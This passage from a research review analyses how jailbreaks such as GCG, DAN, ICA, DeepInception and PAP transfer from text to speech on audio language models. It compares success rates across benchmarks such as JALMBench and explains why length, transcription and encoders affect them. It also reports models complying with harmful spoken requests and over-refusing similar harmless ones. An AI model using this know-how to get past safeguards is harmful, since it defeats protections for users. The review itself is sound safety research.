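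More seriously, the study did not vary length separately from the type of jailbreak. The meaning-preserving jailbreaks were all long when spoken, and the plain requests were short. To test whether length alone was responsible, the researchers could have surrounded a plain request with harmless speech until it lasted as long as a DAN prompt. If its success also fell to zero, the role play would not be the cause of the failure. They could also have included short persuasive prompts, since none of the five jailbreaks shows whether persuasion, which still worked when spoken to ChatGPT's probable cascade, would have worked on Qwen2-Audio.

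The end-to-end models were not a fair test of GCG. The team searched for its strings on the text model from which each system was built. FunAudioLLM still uses that text model to answer, and GCG raised the success rate of written prompts there from 10% to 49%. The end-to-end models had been trained further on audio, so the strings no longer suited them as well. On SpeechGPT, written GCG prompts did no better than plain requests, so we can't learn much from them about how speech weakens a jailbreak.

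The spoken GCG prompts nevertheless did better than plain spoken requests on Qwen2-Audio (19% against 4%) and SpeechGPT (35% against 16%). Chen, Song and colleagues suggest that invented words can reach an end-to-end model because there is no transcription step to remove them. This might explain why GCG did better on these models than on the cascade, but not why it did better on Qwen2-Audio in speech than in writing, where it reached only 8%. Perhaps any strange sounds after a request make a refusal less likely, whether or not they have been optimised. The study has no control for this, such as a request followed by random syllables, so its results don't show that GCG's optimisation still had an effect in speech.

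## What is lost between the written prompt and the model

The cascade could follow most of the spoken jailbreaks, so the recordings must have contained the words, yet the end-to-end models rarely acted on them. Chen, Song and colleagues looked for the reason in the prompts, measuring in an appendix how much of a GCG string is preserved when read aloud and how long the other four jailbreaks last as speech.

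### Symbols and invented words

On average, 7% of a GCG suffix was punctuation, which the researchers say TTS software cannot pronounce. To check the rest, they transcribed the spoken suffixes with the speech recogniser Whisper large v3 and found an average word error rate of 49% against the originals.

Word error rate (WER) counts the words that a transcript replaces, drops or adds:

WER = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) / words in the original

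Suppose someone says "Meet at Khanbaliq station at noon" and the recogniser writes "Meet at Can Balik station at noon". It has replaced one word and added another, so the word error rate is 2/6, or 33%. The sentence is invented, but *Can Speech LLMs Recognize When Audio Evidence Is Insufficient?* (Nesterenko, Doronicheva et al., 2026) reports this error in a cascade's transcripts.

Chen, Song and colleagues give no error rate for ordinary sentences read by the same synthesiser, so their paper doesn't show how much of the 49% error rate is due to GCG. *Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS* (2026), a report on a newer synthesiser, allows a rough comparison because it uses the same recogniser. On ordinary English, the error rate was 2.1% for human recordings and between 1.2% and 2.7% for the synthesisers it compares. The synthesiser that read the GCG strings was older, but its age could hardly account for a rate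 of 49%.

The figure may still be somewhat inflated. If the comparison treated a bracket attached to a word as part of that word, dropping the bracket would count as a word error. The researchers don't say whether they removed punctuation first, so the 7% and the 49% may partly count the same losses.

A readable prompt could survive many such errors because its meaning would still be clear, but a GCG string has no readable meaning to preserve. The search that produces it tests each candidate exactly as written and does not favour strings that still work after a small change. Removing one symbol can also change how a text model splits the neighbouring characters into tokens.

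*Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) measured this fragility in text while studying SmoothLLM, a defence that randomly alters characters in a prompt. GCG's success rate fell steeply as more characters were altered, then levelled off near zero. A few changes often broke the attack. The success rate of PAIR, a method that produces readable prompts, fell more slowly and by less. Some characters in a GCG string mattered much more than others, so losing 7% of the text could break one string and leave another working.

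In a cascade, an optimised string can change twice. The TTS software drops or guesses at the symbols, and then the recogniser, which has learned to produce plausible text, tends to replace invented words with familiar ones that sound similar. The text model therefore receives a different string from the one the search found. An end-to-end model has no transcription step, so it avoids the second change.

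Nesterenko and colleagues provide some independent support for the idea that transcription reduces accuracy when words are hard to recognise. They asked Qwen2-Audio and a Whisper-based cascade the same 88 answerable questions about passages in synthetic and human speech. The cascade's accuracy fell from 94.3% on synthetic speech to 71.6% on human speech, which was harder to transcribe, while Qwen2-Audio's fell only from 90.9% to 81.8%. In a larger set of human recordings, the cascade's errors were concentrated in passages that the recogniser had trouble transcribing, for instance when it turned "Monterey" into "Ontario".

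But the 49% error rate applies to a speech recogniser's transcript, which an end-to-end model never receives. Such a model may preserve more of the sound of a GCG string and still lose what made it work, because the search fitted the string to particular text tokens, whereas the audio encoder supplies vectors or units that represent sounds. Even a perfectly pronounced suffix would therefore reach the language model in a form that the search never tested.

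### How text-to-speech software reads notation

TTS software can convey some punctuation. *Position* (2025), a critique of how researchers evaluate TTS, notes that commas and question marks affect pauses and intonation, but that there is no established measure of how well synthetic speech reflects these marks.

Brackets and operators are a bigger problem. *MathReader* (2025) found that a general TTS model skipped symbols such as \, [ and = when reading mathematical documents. Roychowdhury, Ranjani and colleagues (2025), in *Intelligibility of Text-to-Speech Systems for Mathematical Expressions*, gave five TTS systems formulas in LaTeX, a code for typesetting mathematics. None did well, including those from Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Amazon.

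Newer TTS software can read more notation, but its accuracy depends heavily on the kind. *Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS* tested six systems on written forms that a speaker has to interpret, such as dates, prices and formulas. The paper's own system had the best overall accuracy in English, at 65.7%. It read 78.2% of numbers, dates and times correctly, compared with 61.5% of serial numbers, codes and addresses and 45.1% of formulas, units and symbols. These exact figures deserve some caution because they come from the paper's own benchmark, with a language model as the judge. TTS software probably does worse on GCG strings, since most of them have no accepted reading, while every item in the benchmark has at least one.

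Writing the symbols out as words solves only part of the problem. Roychowdhury and colleagues had language models put 120 formulas into words before synthesis, and asked 49 listeners with a background in science or engineering to write down what they heard. The listeners transcribed nearly all the simple arithmetic correctly, but no more than 29% of the matrices from any of the five systems. They also lost track of grouping. They could write (a² − b²)/a as a² − b²/a, for example, because the two can sound the same unless the speaker pauses in the right place. When human experts read a smaller set of formulas aloud, 97% of the transcriptions were correct.

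Speech can convey grouping, but the synthetic voices often failed to. Word error rate would not measure this loss, since a transcript can contain every word in the right order and still leave the structure unclear. Prompts that imitate computer code could lose their structure in the same way.

Teams that build spoken tests usually rewrite such material before synthesis. *Voxtral* used a language model to turn mathematics and code into speakable text and to split or shorten sentences of more than 250 characters. *KVoiceBench, KOpenAudioBench, and KMMAU* (2026), a set of Korean speech benchmarks, used a rulebook with 11 categories for the same purpose, because a mistake at this stage can change the question. *Lost in Transcription* (Havare, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) converted programming questions so that, for example, "data.user" became "data dot user". It then needed another language model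 to repair transcription errors such as "ask key" for "ASCII".

A programmer understands "data dot user" to mean "data.user", but the two have different tokens. Rewriting text for speech therefore preserves a question's meaning but would break a string that depends on exact tokens. For the same reason, a good score on a spoken benchmark is little evidence that a model would respond to unusual notation in speech as it does in writing.

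### Recordings longer than the model accepts

Chen, Song and colleagues attribute the poor transfer of jailbreaks in ordinary language, such as DAN and ICA, to their length. The table gives the average durations and token counts they measured, and percentages and ratios calculated from those averages. The calculated figures are approximate because individual recordings varied in length.

| Jailbreak | Duration | Share of recording after 30 s | Tokens as audio | Tokens as text | Audio tokens per text token | Share that fits in 512 audio tokens |
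|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepInception | 41 s | 27% | 1,175 | 118 | 10.0 | 44% |
| DAN | 56 s | 46% | 1,688 | 194 | 8.7 | 30% |
| ICA | 57 s | 47% | 1,567 | 193 | 8.1 | 33% |
| Multilingual | 136 s | 78% | 4,082 | 497 | 8.2 | 13% |

The 30-second limit applies to models with a Whisper encoder, such as Qwen2-Audio. Nesterenko and colleagues explain that this encoder has 1,500 positions for sound, which cover 3,000 spectrogram columns of 10 milliseconds each, or 30 seconds in total. When they ran recordings of 43 and 90 seconds through Qwen2-Audio's input software, the output was exactly 30 seconds long each time. Until recently, such limits were common. According to *BLAB* (2025), a benchmark of very long recordings, almost all open-weight audio models could process only 30 seconds or less, because the systems they were built on cut off anything longer.

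If the jailbreak recordings were cut off this way, Qwen2-Audio received about three-quarters of an average DeepInception recording and less than a quarter of a Multilingual one. Where the request falls in the prompt matters even more than how much is cut. An ICA prompt puts its request after the worked examples, so cutting the last 47% would usually leave only examples, with no request for the model to comply with or refuse.

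SpeechGPT has a limit of 512 tokens. When spoken, the four jailbreaks took 27 to 30 audio tokens per second. At a typical rate of 29, audio reaches the limit after about 18 seconds (512/29), less than half the length of even the shortest jailbreak. As text, all four jailbreaks average fewer than 512 tokens, although Multilingual comes close. The limit could explain why SpeechGPT complied with a written prompt but failed to follow the same words in speech.

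The eight- to tenfold increase in tokens would not force a model with room for 4,082 audio tokens to discard any of them, though the model might still process a long audio sequence less well. Chen, Song and colleagues don't specify which part of an overlong prompt SpeechGPT loses, or whether the 512 tokens have to include the model's own instructions.

Multilingual's length is puzzling because an AdvBench request is usually a single sentence, and translating one sentence should not produce more than two minutes of speech. The paper doesn't explain what else the prompt contained. If it repeated the request in several languages, the first 30 seconds might have included a complete version, and the cut would have mattered less than the 78% suggests.

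### An answer to the wrong question

The researchers' only detailed example of a length failure is the spoken ICA prompt in which Qwen2-Audio answered the question from the worked example instead of the real one. A 30-second cut could explain this. If the recording was about as long as the average ICA prompt, the input would have ended partway through the worked example, and the only question in it would have been the one Qwen2-Audio answered. The model may also have received both questions and treated the first as the one to answer. The response alone isn't enough to tell which happened.

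Either way, Qwen2-Audio misunderstood the prompt rather than refusing it, since it gave a harmful answer to a question that its safety training should have covered. If many of the other ICA attempts went the same way, the model could have given many harmful responses despite the attack's success rate of zero. A second judge that checked for any harmful content, whether or not it answered the final question, would have shown how common this was.

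DAN prompts may have failed differently. If the role play ends before the request, the model has a character to play but no task, so instead of refusing, it might accept the role, ask what the speaker wants or describe the recording.

### Did length cause the failures?

The limits are well documented and the recordings' average lengths exceeded them, but Chen, Song and colleagues did not test whether this caused the jailbreaks to fail. They neither shortened a jailbreak to fit the limit nor ran the same recording with the limit lifted. Their evidence is that long prompts failed on models with short limits, and that one example fits the explanation.

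The results on Qwen2-Audio also fit, because DeepInception would have lost the least if the audio were cut off at 30 seconds, and it was the only one of the four jailbreaks that still worked well there. However, the four also differ in structure and in where they place the request, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of length.

The DAN recordings averaged 56 seconds, with a standard deviation of 18 seconds. If their lengths followed a bell curve, about 7% would have been shorter than 30 seconds, which is three or four of the 50. Those recordings should have reached Qwen2-Audio uncut, yet none of them worked. This is only a hint that something besides the cut was involved, because the real distribution may not have included any recordings that short. Comparing the results for recordings just above and below 30 seconds would be more informative.

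There is also evidence that Qwen2-Audio can use more than 30 seconds of sound. *Extending Audio Context for Long-Form Understanding in Large Audio-Language Models* (2025) reports that the model's performance stayed fairly steady on recordings up to about two minutes long, possibly because its training included prompts with several recordings. The researchers tested ways to extend a model's range without retraining it. On ten-minute recordings, one method reached 28.5% accuracy when they set Qwen2-Audio's normal range at 30 seconds and 48% when they set it at two minutes.

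This seems to contradict the finding that exactly 30 seconds reached the model. Most likely, the encoder can process only 30 seconds at once, but the language model can use several encoded pieces if the software supplies them. In that case, how much of a 56-second jailbreak Qwen2-Audio received depended on how the researchers prepared the recording. Chen, Song and colleagues write that the encoder's limit is fixed but don't describe any splitting, so the model probably received a shortened recording. If they did split the recordings, DAN's failure would need another explanation.

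Nesterenko and colleagues' results show how easily length can be blamed for errors it may not have caused. Qwen2-Audio correctly answered 33.3% of 30 questions about facts stated in synthetic recordings of 31 to 55 seconds, and 90.9% of 88 questions about facts stated in synthetic recordings trimmed to 30 seconds. The researchers attribute the lower score to the untrimmed length. But the model receives 30 seconds in both cases, so the extra length should matter only when the answer comes after the cut, which was true of just one of the 24 answers whose position they could check. The two sets of questions also differed, which may account for some of the difference in scores.

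Speech synthesis can also garble long prompts. *Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS* tested six systems on reading long English texts in a single pass. CosyVoice3's word error rate rose from 7% for texts of about 250 words to 39% for texts of about 450, while VoxCPM2's stayed below 5% throughout. Researchers using a system like CosyVoice3 could easily attribute a jailbreak's failure to the audio model's robustness when the cause was garbled speech.

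This probably didn't happen to Chen, Song and colleagues. The Coqui software they used normally synthesises each sentence separately and joins the results, according to its documentation. The cascade's success with the spoken jailbreaks also suggests that the recordings were clear. However, they report a word error rate only for GCG, and one for the long jailbreaks would have been more direct evidence.

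Many newer models accept much longer audio. *MuLA-Bench* (2026), a multilingual test of long recordings, lists a limit of 40 minutes for Qwen3-Omni. The average Multilingual jailbreak would fill less than 6% of that. Some commercial models already accepted more than 30 seconds of audio when Chen, Song and colleagues first published their results. *BLAB* lists limits of eight minutes for GPT-4o and 9.5 hours for Google's Gemini models.

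A model that can take in a whole recording may still fail to understand it. In *LongAudioSpan* (2026), a benchmark whose longest recordings run to about 90 minutes, scores fell steadily as the recordings grew longer. Models did better with text than with audio, and *LongAudioSpan* attributes the gap to the difficulty of finding a few relevant facts in a long and repetitive signal. Those recordings are many times longer than a spoken jailbreak, so the results don't show how much difficulty a one-minute prompt would cause. But a 30-second cutoff can no longer explain why DAN or ICA might fail on a model like Qwen3-Omni.

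## A benchmark of twelve models, with different voices and encoders

Most of the poor transfer described so far was measured on a few early models with one synthetic voice. *JALMBench*, which Peng and colleagues presented at the ICLR 2026 conference, covers twelve models and a range of voices. Its four converted jailbreaks succeeded on average 43.0% of the time as text and 44.3% as speech, whereas Chen, Song and colleagues had measured 42.7% and 9.1%. But the averages in *JALMBench* combine large losses on some models with large gains on others.

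### Results by jailbreak and model

Peng and colleagues collected 246 harmful requests from AdvBench and three other safety benchmarks and converted them to speech with Google's TTS software, using a neutral American voice. They tested each request on its own and inside four jailbreaks: ICA, DAN, DeepInception and PAP. GPT-4o judged the responses. Human annotators disagreed with GPT-4o on only three of 180 responses, all of which it had wrongly counted as successes.

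The table gives success rates in per cent, first for text and then for speech. It lists the models in order of how many spoken science questions they answered correctly from the set that *VoiceBench* used.

| Model | Encoder | Spoken questions correct | Plain request | DeepInception | DAN | ICA (best of 3) | PAP (best of 40) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-Audio | not public | 88.6 | 0.8 → 3.3 | 2.0 → 24.8 | 0.8 → 5.7 | 0.0 → 3.7 | 74.4 → 82.9 |
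| Gemini 2.0 Flash | not public | 87.0 | 4.1 → 5.7 | 15.0 → 31.7 | 12.2 → 72.4 | 0.0 → 66.3 | 77.6 → 83.7 |
| VITA-1.5 | continuous | 71.2 | 12.6 → 14.6 | 36.6 → 39.4 | 23.6 → 27.6 | 1.6 → 35.4 | 85.4 → 88.6 |
| GLM-4-Voice | discrete | 52.5 | 18.7 → 19.5 | 43.1 → 26.0 | 61.0 → 62.6 | 14.3 → 42.3 | 90.7 → 93.5 |
| Qwen2-Audio | continuous | 44.2 | 6.9 → 7.3 | 62.2 → 28.9 | 27.6 → 26.0 | 1.2 → 0.0 | 86.6 → 93.5 |
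| DiVA | continuous | 36.0 | 5.3 → 7.7 | 8.1 → 1.2 | 0.8 → 0.0 | 0.0 → 0.0 | 88.0 → 87.4 |
| Freeze-Omni | continuous | 30.8 | 9.8 → 13.0 | 21.5 → 19.9 | 23.2 → 26.8 | 0.0 → 98.4 | 87.0 → 95.9 |
| VITA-1.0 | continuous | 29.9 | 12.6 → 41.5 | 72.8 → 36.2 | 21.5 → 19.1 | 16.3 → 67.5 | 84.6 → 91.1 |
| LLaMA-Omni | continuous | 27.3 | 9.6 → 58.9 | 10.6 → 35.4 | 25.2 → 11.4 | 0.0 → 93.1 | 94.3 → 94.7 |
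| Spirit LM | discrete | 9.7 | 56.1 → 27.2 | 27.6 → 2.8 | 49.2 → 12.6 | 95.1 → 59.3 | 89.0 → 89.8 |
| SpeechGPT | discrete | 3.3 | 29.8 → 20.7 | 73.6 → 13.8 | 69.9 → 1.2 | 33.1 → 0.0 | 89.4 → 93.1 |
| SALMONN | continuous | 2.6 | 38.2 → 38.6 | 68.3 → 1.6 | 83.3 → 8.5 | 26.0 → 41.1 | 88.2 → 90.2 |
| Average | | 40.3 | 17.0 → 21.5 | 36.8 → 21.8 | 33.2 → 22.8 | 15.6 → 42.3 | 86.3 → 90.4 |

Plain requests succeeded more often as speech on ten of the twelve models, but on eight of those the difference was 3.2 points or less. LLaMA-Omni and VITA-1.0 account for the higher average success rate for speech. Without them, the average was 18.2% for text and 15.8% for speech.

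DAN and DeepInception show transfer most clearly because each request got only one try. In writing, both roughly doubled the success rate of a plain request. In speech, they added almost nothing on average, succeeding 22.8% and 21.8% of the time, against 21.5% for the plain request. In seven cases, one of the two worked on more than half of the requests in writing, and in six of those the rate fell by at least half in speech. Chen, Song and colleagues found the same pattern in a smaller set of models.

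Converting the jailbreaks to speech reduced their success most on SALMONN and SpeechGPT, which also scored lowest on the spoken questions. The drop was also large on Spirit LM, which had the next-lowest score. The question scores support Peng and colleagues' view that SpeechGPT and Spirit LM handle audio poorly. Guessing would have earned 25%, so scores below 10% suggest that these models often failed to choose an option. SALMONN, however, complied with plain requests equally often as text and as speech, so it could evidently understand a short spoken sentence, but DAN and DeepInception almost stopped working on it when they were spoken.

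On the three models with the best question scores, every jailbreak worked more often as speech than as text. The most striking increase was for DAN on Gemini, whose success rate rose from 12.2% to 72.4%. Gemini complied with only 5.7% of spoken requests without a jailbreak, so its ordinary refusals did carry over to speech. One possible explanation is that Google had trained the model to resist DAN and similar prompts in writing, and this training carried over less well.

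Some of this contrast between weak and strong models is unavoidable, because DAN worked on only 0.8% of written requests to GPT-4o-Audio and could hardly have done worse in speech. But neither jailbreak became much less effective in speech against VITA-1.5, even though both worked often enough in text for a large drop to be possible.

Each result also depends on very few jailbreak prompts. Peng and colleagues drew one DAN template at random from more than 1,400 and used it for all 246 requests. The choice of prompt can matter a lot. On Qwen2-Audio, their template went from 27.6% as text to 26.0% as speech, while the DAN prompts in the earlier study went from 100% to zero.

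### How the scoring affects PAP and ICA

PAP's success rates of 86.3% and 90.4% depend heavily on the best-of-40 rule. Successful attacks took 12.7 attempts on average, so a single persuasive prompt must have worked much less often. The rule can also produce a high success rate against a model that handles speech poorly. SpeechGPT answered only 3.3% of the spoken questions correctly, but PAP succeeded against it on 93.1% of requests in speech, slightly more than in writing.

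Judging errors also add up over 40 attempts. If GPT-4o wrongly judged 0.5% of harmless responses to be harmful (a hypothetical rate), and the errors were independent, about 18% of requests would count as successes even if the model never gave a harmful answer. Even so, PAP's results suggest that a persistent attacker can succeed about as often in speech as in text.

ICA's success rate rose from 15.6% in text to 42.3% in speech. Both figures count the best of three prompts, which contained one, two or three worked examples, so the number of prompts tried doesn't explain the rise. In speech, the one-example prompt alone succeeded 30.9% of the time, about twice the best-of-three rate in text.

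Some of the rise may come from how the researchers entered the written prompts. Six models, including LLaMA-Omni, Freeze-Omni and both versions of VITA, required an audio input, so the team added a second of silence to the text. Freeze-Omni accepted text only as part of its system prompt, a developer's standing instructions to a model. Its written ICA prompts therefore arrived as instructions alongside a silent recording, which is a different test from a spoken request. The rise on Freeze-Omni, from zero to 98.4%, is the largest in the table. The input method can't explain the whole pattern, because ICA also rose from zero to 66.3% on Gemini, which didn't need the silence.

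The judge's instructions may have contributed too. Under them, a response that contains clearly prohibited content but doesn't directly fulfil the request scores 4, which counts as a success. An answer to the worked example's question, like the one Qwen2-Audio gave in the earlier study, might therefore have counted as a success here instead of a failure. Peng and colleagues don't report how often this happened.

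Adding more examples generally made spoken ICA prompts less effective. The average success rate fell from 30.9% with one example to 18.9% with two and 10.6% with three. Peng and colleagues attribute the fall to length, since the three-example recordings averaged 330.4 seconds, longer than many of the models could process. These recordings were nearly six times as long as the ICA recordings in the earlier study.

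Length is a better explanation for the results on Freeze-Omni than for those on Gemini. On Freeze-Omni, the prompt's success rate fell steadily from 94.3% to 54.1% as examples were added. On Gemini, it was 1.2% with one example, 65.9% with two and 0.4% with three, even though Gemini models can process hours of audio. Since the same examples preceded all 246 requests, an oddity in one prompt could have caused that jump. Peng and colleagues also don't report the written results by number of examples, so the third example may have made the written prompt less effective too.

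### Different voices and human recordings

If models comply less often because synthetic speech is unlike the speech they trained on, a more natural or familiar voice should raise the success rate. Peng and colleagues tested this with the plain requests by varying the speaker's gender and accent, trying three other TTS systems, and having six PhD students read all 246 requests aloud. The students were a man and a woman from each of three groups: Chinese, Indian and white American.

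| Voice | Average success rate | Largest change on one model, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Default Google voice | 22.1% | |
| Male | 23.5% | +8.1 (Qwen2-Audio) |
| Female | 23.4% | +8.1 (Qwen2-Audio) |
| British accent | 22.1% | −19.5 (SALMONN) |
| Indian accent | 24.5% | +11.4 (Spirit LM) |
| Australian accent | 23.8% | +13.0 (Spirit LM) |
| F5-TTS | 22.0% | −1.6 (GLM-4-Voice) |
| MMS-TTS | 21.9% | −2.4 (LLaMA-Omni) |
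| SpeechT5 | 22.8% | +6.8 (Spirit LM) |
| Human speakers | 21.5% | −5.1 (SALMONN) |

(The default voice averages 22.1% here and 21.5% in the main results because the paper gives two different figures for GLM-4-Voice, 26.4% and 19.5%.)

Human recordings had a lower success rate than synthetic ones on ten of the twelve models, though most of the differences were tiny. This counts against Chen, Song and colleagues' suggestion that a mismatch with TTS recordings made attacks on SpeechGPT less successful. In *JALMBench*, SpeechGPT complied with 20.7% of requests in the default synthetic voice and 21.0% when people read them.

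A study of ordinary questions supports the same conclusion. *Hearing is Believing?* (2026), on models' tendency to agree with users, compared synthetic and human readings of 100 maths problems. GPT-4o-Mini-Audio solved 95% of the synthetic versions and an average of 95.7% of the human ones, while Qwen2-Audio solved 47% and 49% respectively.

Accents had larger effects on particular models, but the direction varied. A British accent raised Spirit LM's rate by 12.6 points and lowered SALMONN's by 19.5, while the average stayed the same. *Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security* (Aloufi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) also found that a speaker's accent and emotion could change how harmful a model's answer was when the words stayed the same. The voice can therefore affect how a given model responds even if synthetic speech is not safer in general.

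Small acoustic differences can also change a model's output even when it recognizes every word. *LALM-as-a-Judge* (2026) used audio models to rate the safety of harmless recorded conversations. Replacing one speaker's turn with a synthetic version raised the safety score by 0.014 to 0.031 on every model tested, although transcription errors barely increased. This shift is far too small to explain a jailbreak's success rate falling from 70% to 1%.

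How a speaker delivers a request can matter more than whether the voice is synthetic. *Now You Hear Me* (2026) reports the same pattern for human and synthetic readings in a small check with 20 requests.

Changing the language had a much larger effect than changing the voice. The average success rate was 22.1% in English and lower in all nine other languages tested, including Chinese (18.9%), French (13.3%) and Russian (6.5%). Peng and colleagues suspect that the models had too little training data in these languages. Qwen2-Audio's rate, however, rose from 7.3% in English to 27.2% in Portuguese. These results can't show what speech contributed, because translation changes the words as well as the sound, and the researchers didn't test the translated requests as text.

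All of these voice tests used plain requests, which averaged 12 words. An unfamiliar voice might cause more trouble in a minute-long role play, where small errors can build up. But for short requests, the evidence against acoustic mismatch as a general explanation is fairly strong.

### Which refusals carry over to speech

LLaMA-Omni and VITA-1.0 refused most plain requests as text but complied with many of them as speech. Peng and colleagues attribute this to insufficient safety training for audio. In most of the other models, refusals learned from text seem to have carried over well to speech. DiVA, for example, complied with 5.3% of plain requests as text and 7.7% as speech.

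The underlying text model can't explain the difference. Foo and Lee (2026), in *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models*, tested three models built on Llama 3.1 with harmful spoken requests. Ultravox refused 83% of them and DeSTA2.5 refused 87%, while LLaMA-Omni refused almost none. All three models give the text model continuous vectors, so the problem isn't continuous encoding as such either. What remains is how the developers connected the encoder to the text model and trained the combination. (DeSTA2.5 also receives a transcript of the speech, which may help it refuse, but Ultravox doesn't.)

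Foo and Lee also found that, in all five models they analysed, the tendency to refuse a spoken request depended mainly on the middle and later layers of the inherited text model, and very little on the features they tested where audio enters it. They claim only that refusal depends on those layers, not that it is computed there. In Qwen2.5-Omni, a pattern of internal activity linked to refusing written requests was almost as important for refusing spoken ones. These results fit the view that an audio model refuses using what it learned from text, as long as the speech reaches the text model in a form it can use.

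This would explain why safety in speech varies so much between models whose developers did little safety training in audio, but not why converted jailbreaks fail. Weaker refusals should make a jailbreak more successful in speech. But LLaMA-Omni had the weakest spoken refusals of any model, and DAN still succeeded less often on it in speech (11.4%) than in writing (25.2%). The plain spoken request succeeded 58.9% of the time. Most likely, LLaMA-Omni lost track of the request inside the longer DAN recording.

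### Discrete units and interleaved training

Peng and colleagues argue that safety carries over best when a model turns speech into discrete units and trains on interleaved data, in which stretches of speech and text alternate in one sequence. They call this the most promising route to robust models and warn that continuous encoders have a "fatal" mismatch between speech and text unless developers correct it.

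Their main example is GLM-4-Voice, which turns every 80 milliseconds of sound into one unit. It complied with 18.7% of plain requests as text and 19.5% as speech. The researchers also plotted the model's internal representations of harmless requests, harmful requests and PAP prompts, and found that the spoken and written versions overlapped. But in LLaMA-Omni, all the spoken prompts fell into a single cluster, whether or not they were harmful.

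The success rates don't support a general advantage for discrete encoders. On five of the seven models with continuous encoders, the spoken and written rates for plain requests were within 3.2 points of each other. The difference on Qwen2-Audio and SALMONN was 0.4 points, or one request, which is smaller than on GLM-4-Voice. Qwen2-Audio was also much safer than GLM-4-Voice in both speech and text, and Peng and colleagues' own plots show it separating harmful from harmless speech. If the correct spoken rate for GLM-4-Voice is the 26.4% in the voice tests, its difference grows to 7.7 points, larger than on any of those five models.

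The other two discrete models, SpeechGPT and Spirit LM, had large differences between speech and text. Poor audio ability may explain these differences, but that leaves only one model to support the case for discrete units. The case for interleaving is no stronger, because Spirit LM also interleaves speech units with text. Spirit LM complied with 56.1% of plain written requests, so it may have had few refusals to carry over to speech.

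Peng and colleagues make a narrower claim in the abstract published with their conference poster, where they credit interleaving with more robust transfer of safety and don't mention discrete units. Even this is hard to establish by comparing finished models, because the twelve differ in their text models, size, training data and safety training as well as their encoders. Aloufi and colleagues warn that evaluations often group systems with quite different structures, which makes it hard to link a result to a design choice. A proper test would train several versions of one text model on the same recordings, changing only the encoder or the use of interleaved data.

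### Measuring and training refusals in audio

A low success rate in *JALMBench* doesn't show that a model refused. Aloufi and colleagues measured refusals more directly on Qwen2-Audio and Microsoft's Phi-4-Multimodal. They converted 1,400 harmful requests to speech in a single voice, used a language model to check whether each response showed that the audio model had understood the request, and counted only the requests it had understood.

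Of these, Qwen2-Audio refused 46%, answered 42% harmlessly without refusing, and answered 11% harmfully. The figures for Phi-4-Multimodal were 50%, 40% and 10%. So even when a model understands a harmful request and doesn't comply, it often gives a harmless answer instead of refusing.

Aloufi and colleagues also found that switching from text to speech reduced safety, relative to the written result, by 31% for Qwen2-Audio and 22% for Phi-4-Multimodal. Peng and colleagues found almost no difference for Qwen2-Audio. The two studies used different requests, and Aloufi and colleagues counted risky answers as unsafe even if they came with a warning. Misunderstood requests may also matter, because Peng and colleagues count a confused answer as a failed attack. A model that misunderstands some spoken requests can therefore have the same attack success rate for text and speech while complying more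 often with the spoken requests it does understand.

Newer models can refuse plain spoken requests reliably. Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2026), in *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs*, read all 520 AdvBench requests to three models in a synthetic voice. Audio Flamingo 3 complied with 7.7%, Kimi-Audio with 4.6% and Qwen2.5-Omni with 0.2% (one request). The rates were higher on a second set of harmful requests, ranging from 3.4% to 14.2%.

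Roh and colleagues argue that these refusals are fragile because the models inherited them from text and never had them reinforced by safety training in audio. To support this, they trained the models further on harmless recordings. With randomly chosen recordings, the success rate of harmful requests to Qwen2.5-Omni rose from 0.2% to between 5% and 12%, depending on the amount of data.

They also compared training on recordings with training on transcripts of the same harmless questions. In one comparison, the recordings raised Audio Flamingo 3's rate from 7.7% to 20.2%, while the transcripts lowered it to 2.1%. On Qwen2.5-Omni, the rate was higher after training on transcripts (16.4%) than after training on recordings (9.4%). Which form of training weakens spoken refusals more therefore depends on the model. All three models have encoders from the Whisper family, so the results may not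 apply to other designs.

Few studies have tried to teach models to refuse harmful spoken requests. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SARSteer*, knew of only two earlier defences for audio models, of which only RRS involved safety training. Their tests show why such training also needs harmless examples. Qwen2-Audio refused 62% of harmful spoken requests, but also 21.6% of harmless ones with similar wording, such as a question about how to get an official bank statement, where the harmful version asked about a fake one. Adding a safety instruction to the prompt raised these refusal rates to 90% and 63.6%. A model trained or instructed this way would resist more spoken jailbreaks, but partly by refusing any request that sounded like one, including harmless requests.

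## Results on newer models that handle text and audio together

In *JALMBench*, converted jailbreaks lost the most effectiveness on models that were bad at answering spoken questions. If poor understanding was the main obstacle, such attacks should transfer better to omni-models, which developers train on text and audio together. Chen, Yu and colleagues compared written and spoken jailbreaks on four open omni-models and OpenAI's GPT-4o-audio. Persuasive prompts worked about as well in speech as in writing on four of the five models, but every jailbreak lost more than half its effect on the fifth, InteractiveOmni.

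### Harmfulness scores as text and as speech

The researchers applied three jailbreaks to 100 requests from JailbreakBench, a standard set of harmful requests in ten categories. PAP uses persuasion, and ReNeLLM hides the request inside another task, such as improving a piece of code. AutoDAN-Turbo automatically generates strategies and keeps a library of those that work. The researchers converted the prompts to speech with OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini-tts.

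The table gives average StrongREJECT scores, from 0 (harmless) to 1 (fully harmful), first for text and then for speech. The last row is from a repeat of the experiment with 100 AdvBench requests.

| Model | Plain request | PAP | AutoDAN-Turbo | ReNeLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-3B | 0.02 → 0.06 | 0.79 → 0.83 | 0.88 → 0.77 | 0.57 → 0.24 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 0.02 → 0.04 | 0.84 → 0.84 | 0.88 → 0.79 | 0.62 → 0.36 |
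| Qwen3-Omni | 0.03 → 0.04 | 0.88 → 0.83 | 0.90 → 0.87 | 0.88 → 0.74 |
| InteractiveOmni | 0.07 → 0.09 | 0.83 → 0.35 | 0.94 → 0.33 | 0.68 → 0.21 |
| GPT-4o-audio | 0.06 → 0.04 | 0.75 → 0.74 | 0.75 → 0.62 | 0.80 → 0.69 |
| Average | 0.04 → 0.05 | 0.82 → 0.72 | 0.87 → 0.68 | 0.71 → 0.45 |
| Average on AdvBench | 0.03 → 0.01 | 0.85 → 0.71 | 0.93 → 0.63 | 0.70 → 0.45 |

(These scores are from the May 2026 revision of the paper. The first version gave slightly lower spoken averages for PAP and AutoDAN-Turbo.)

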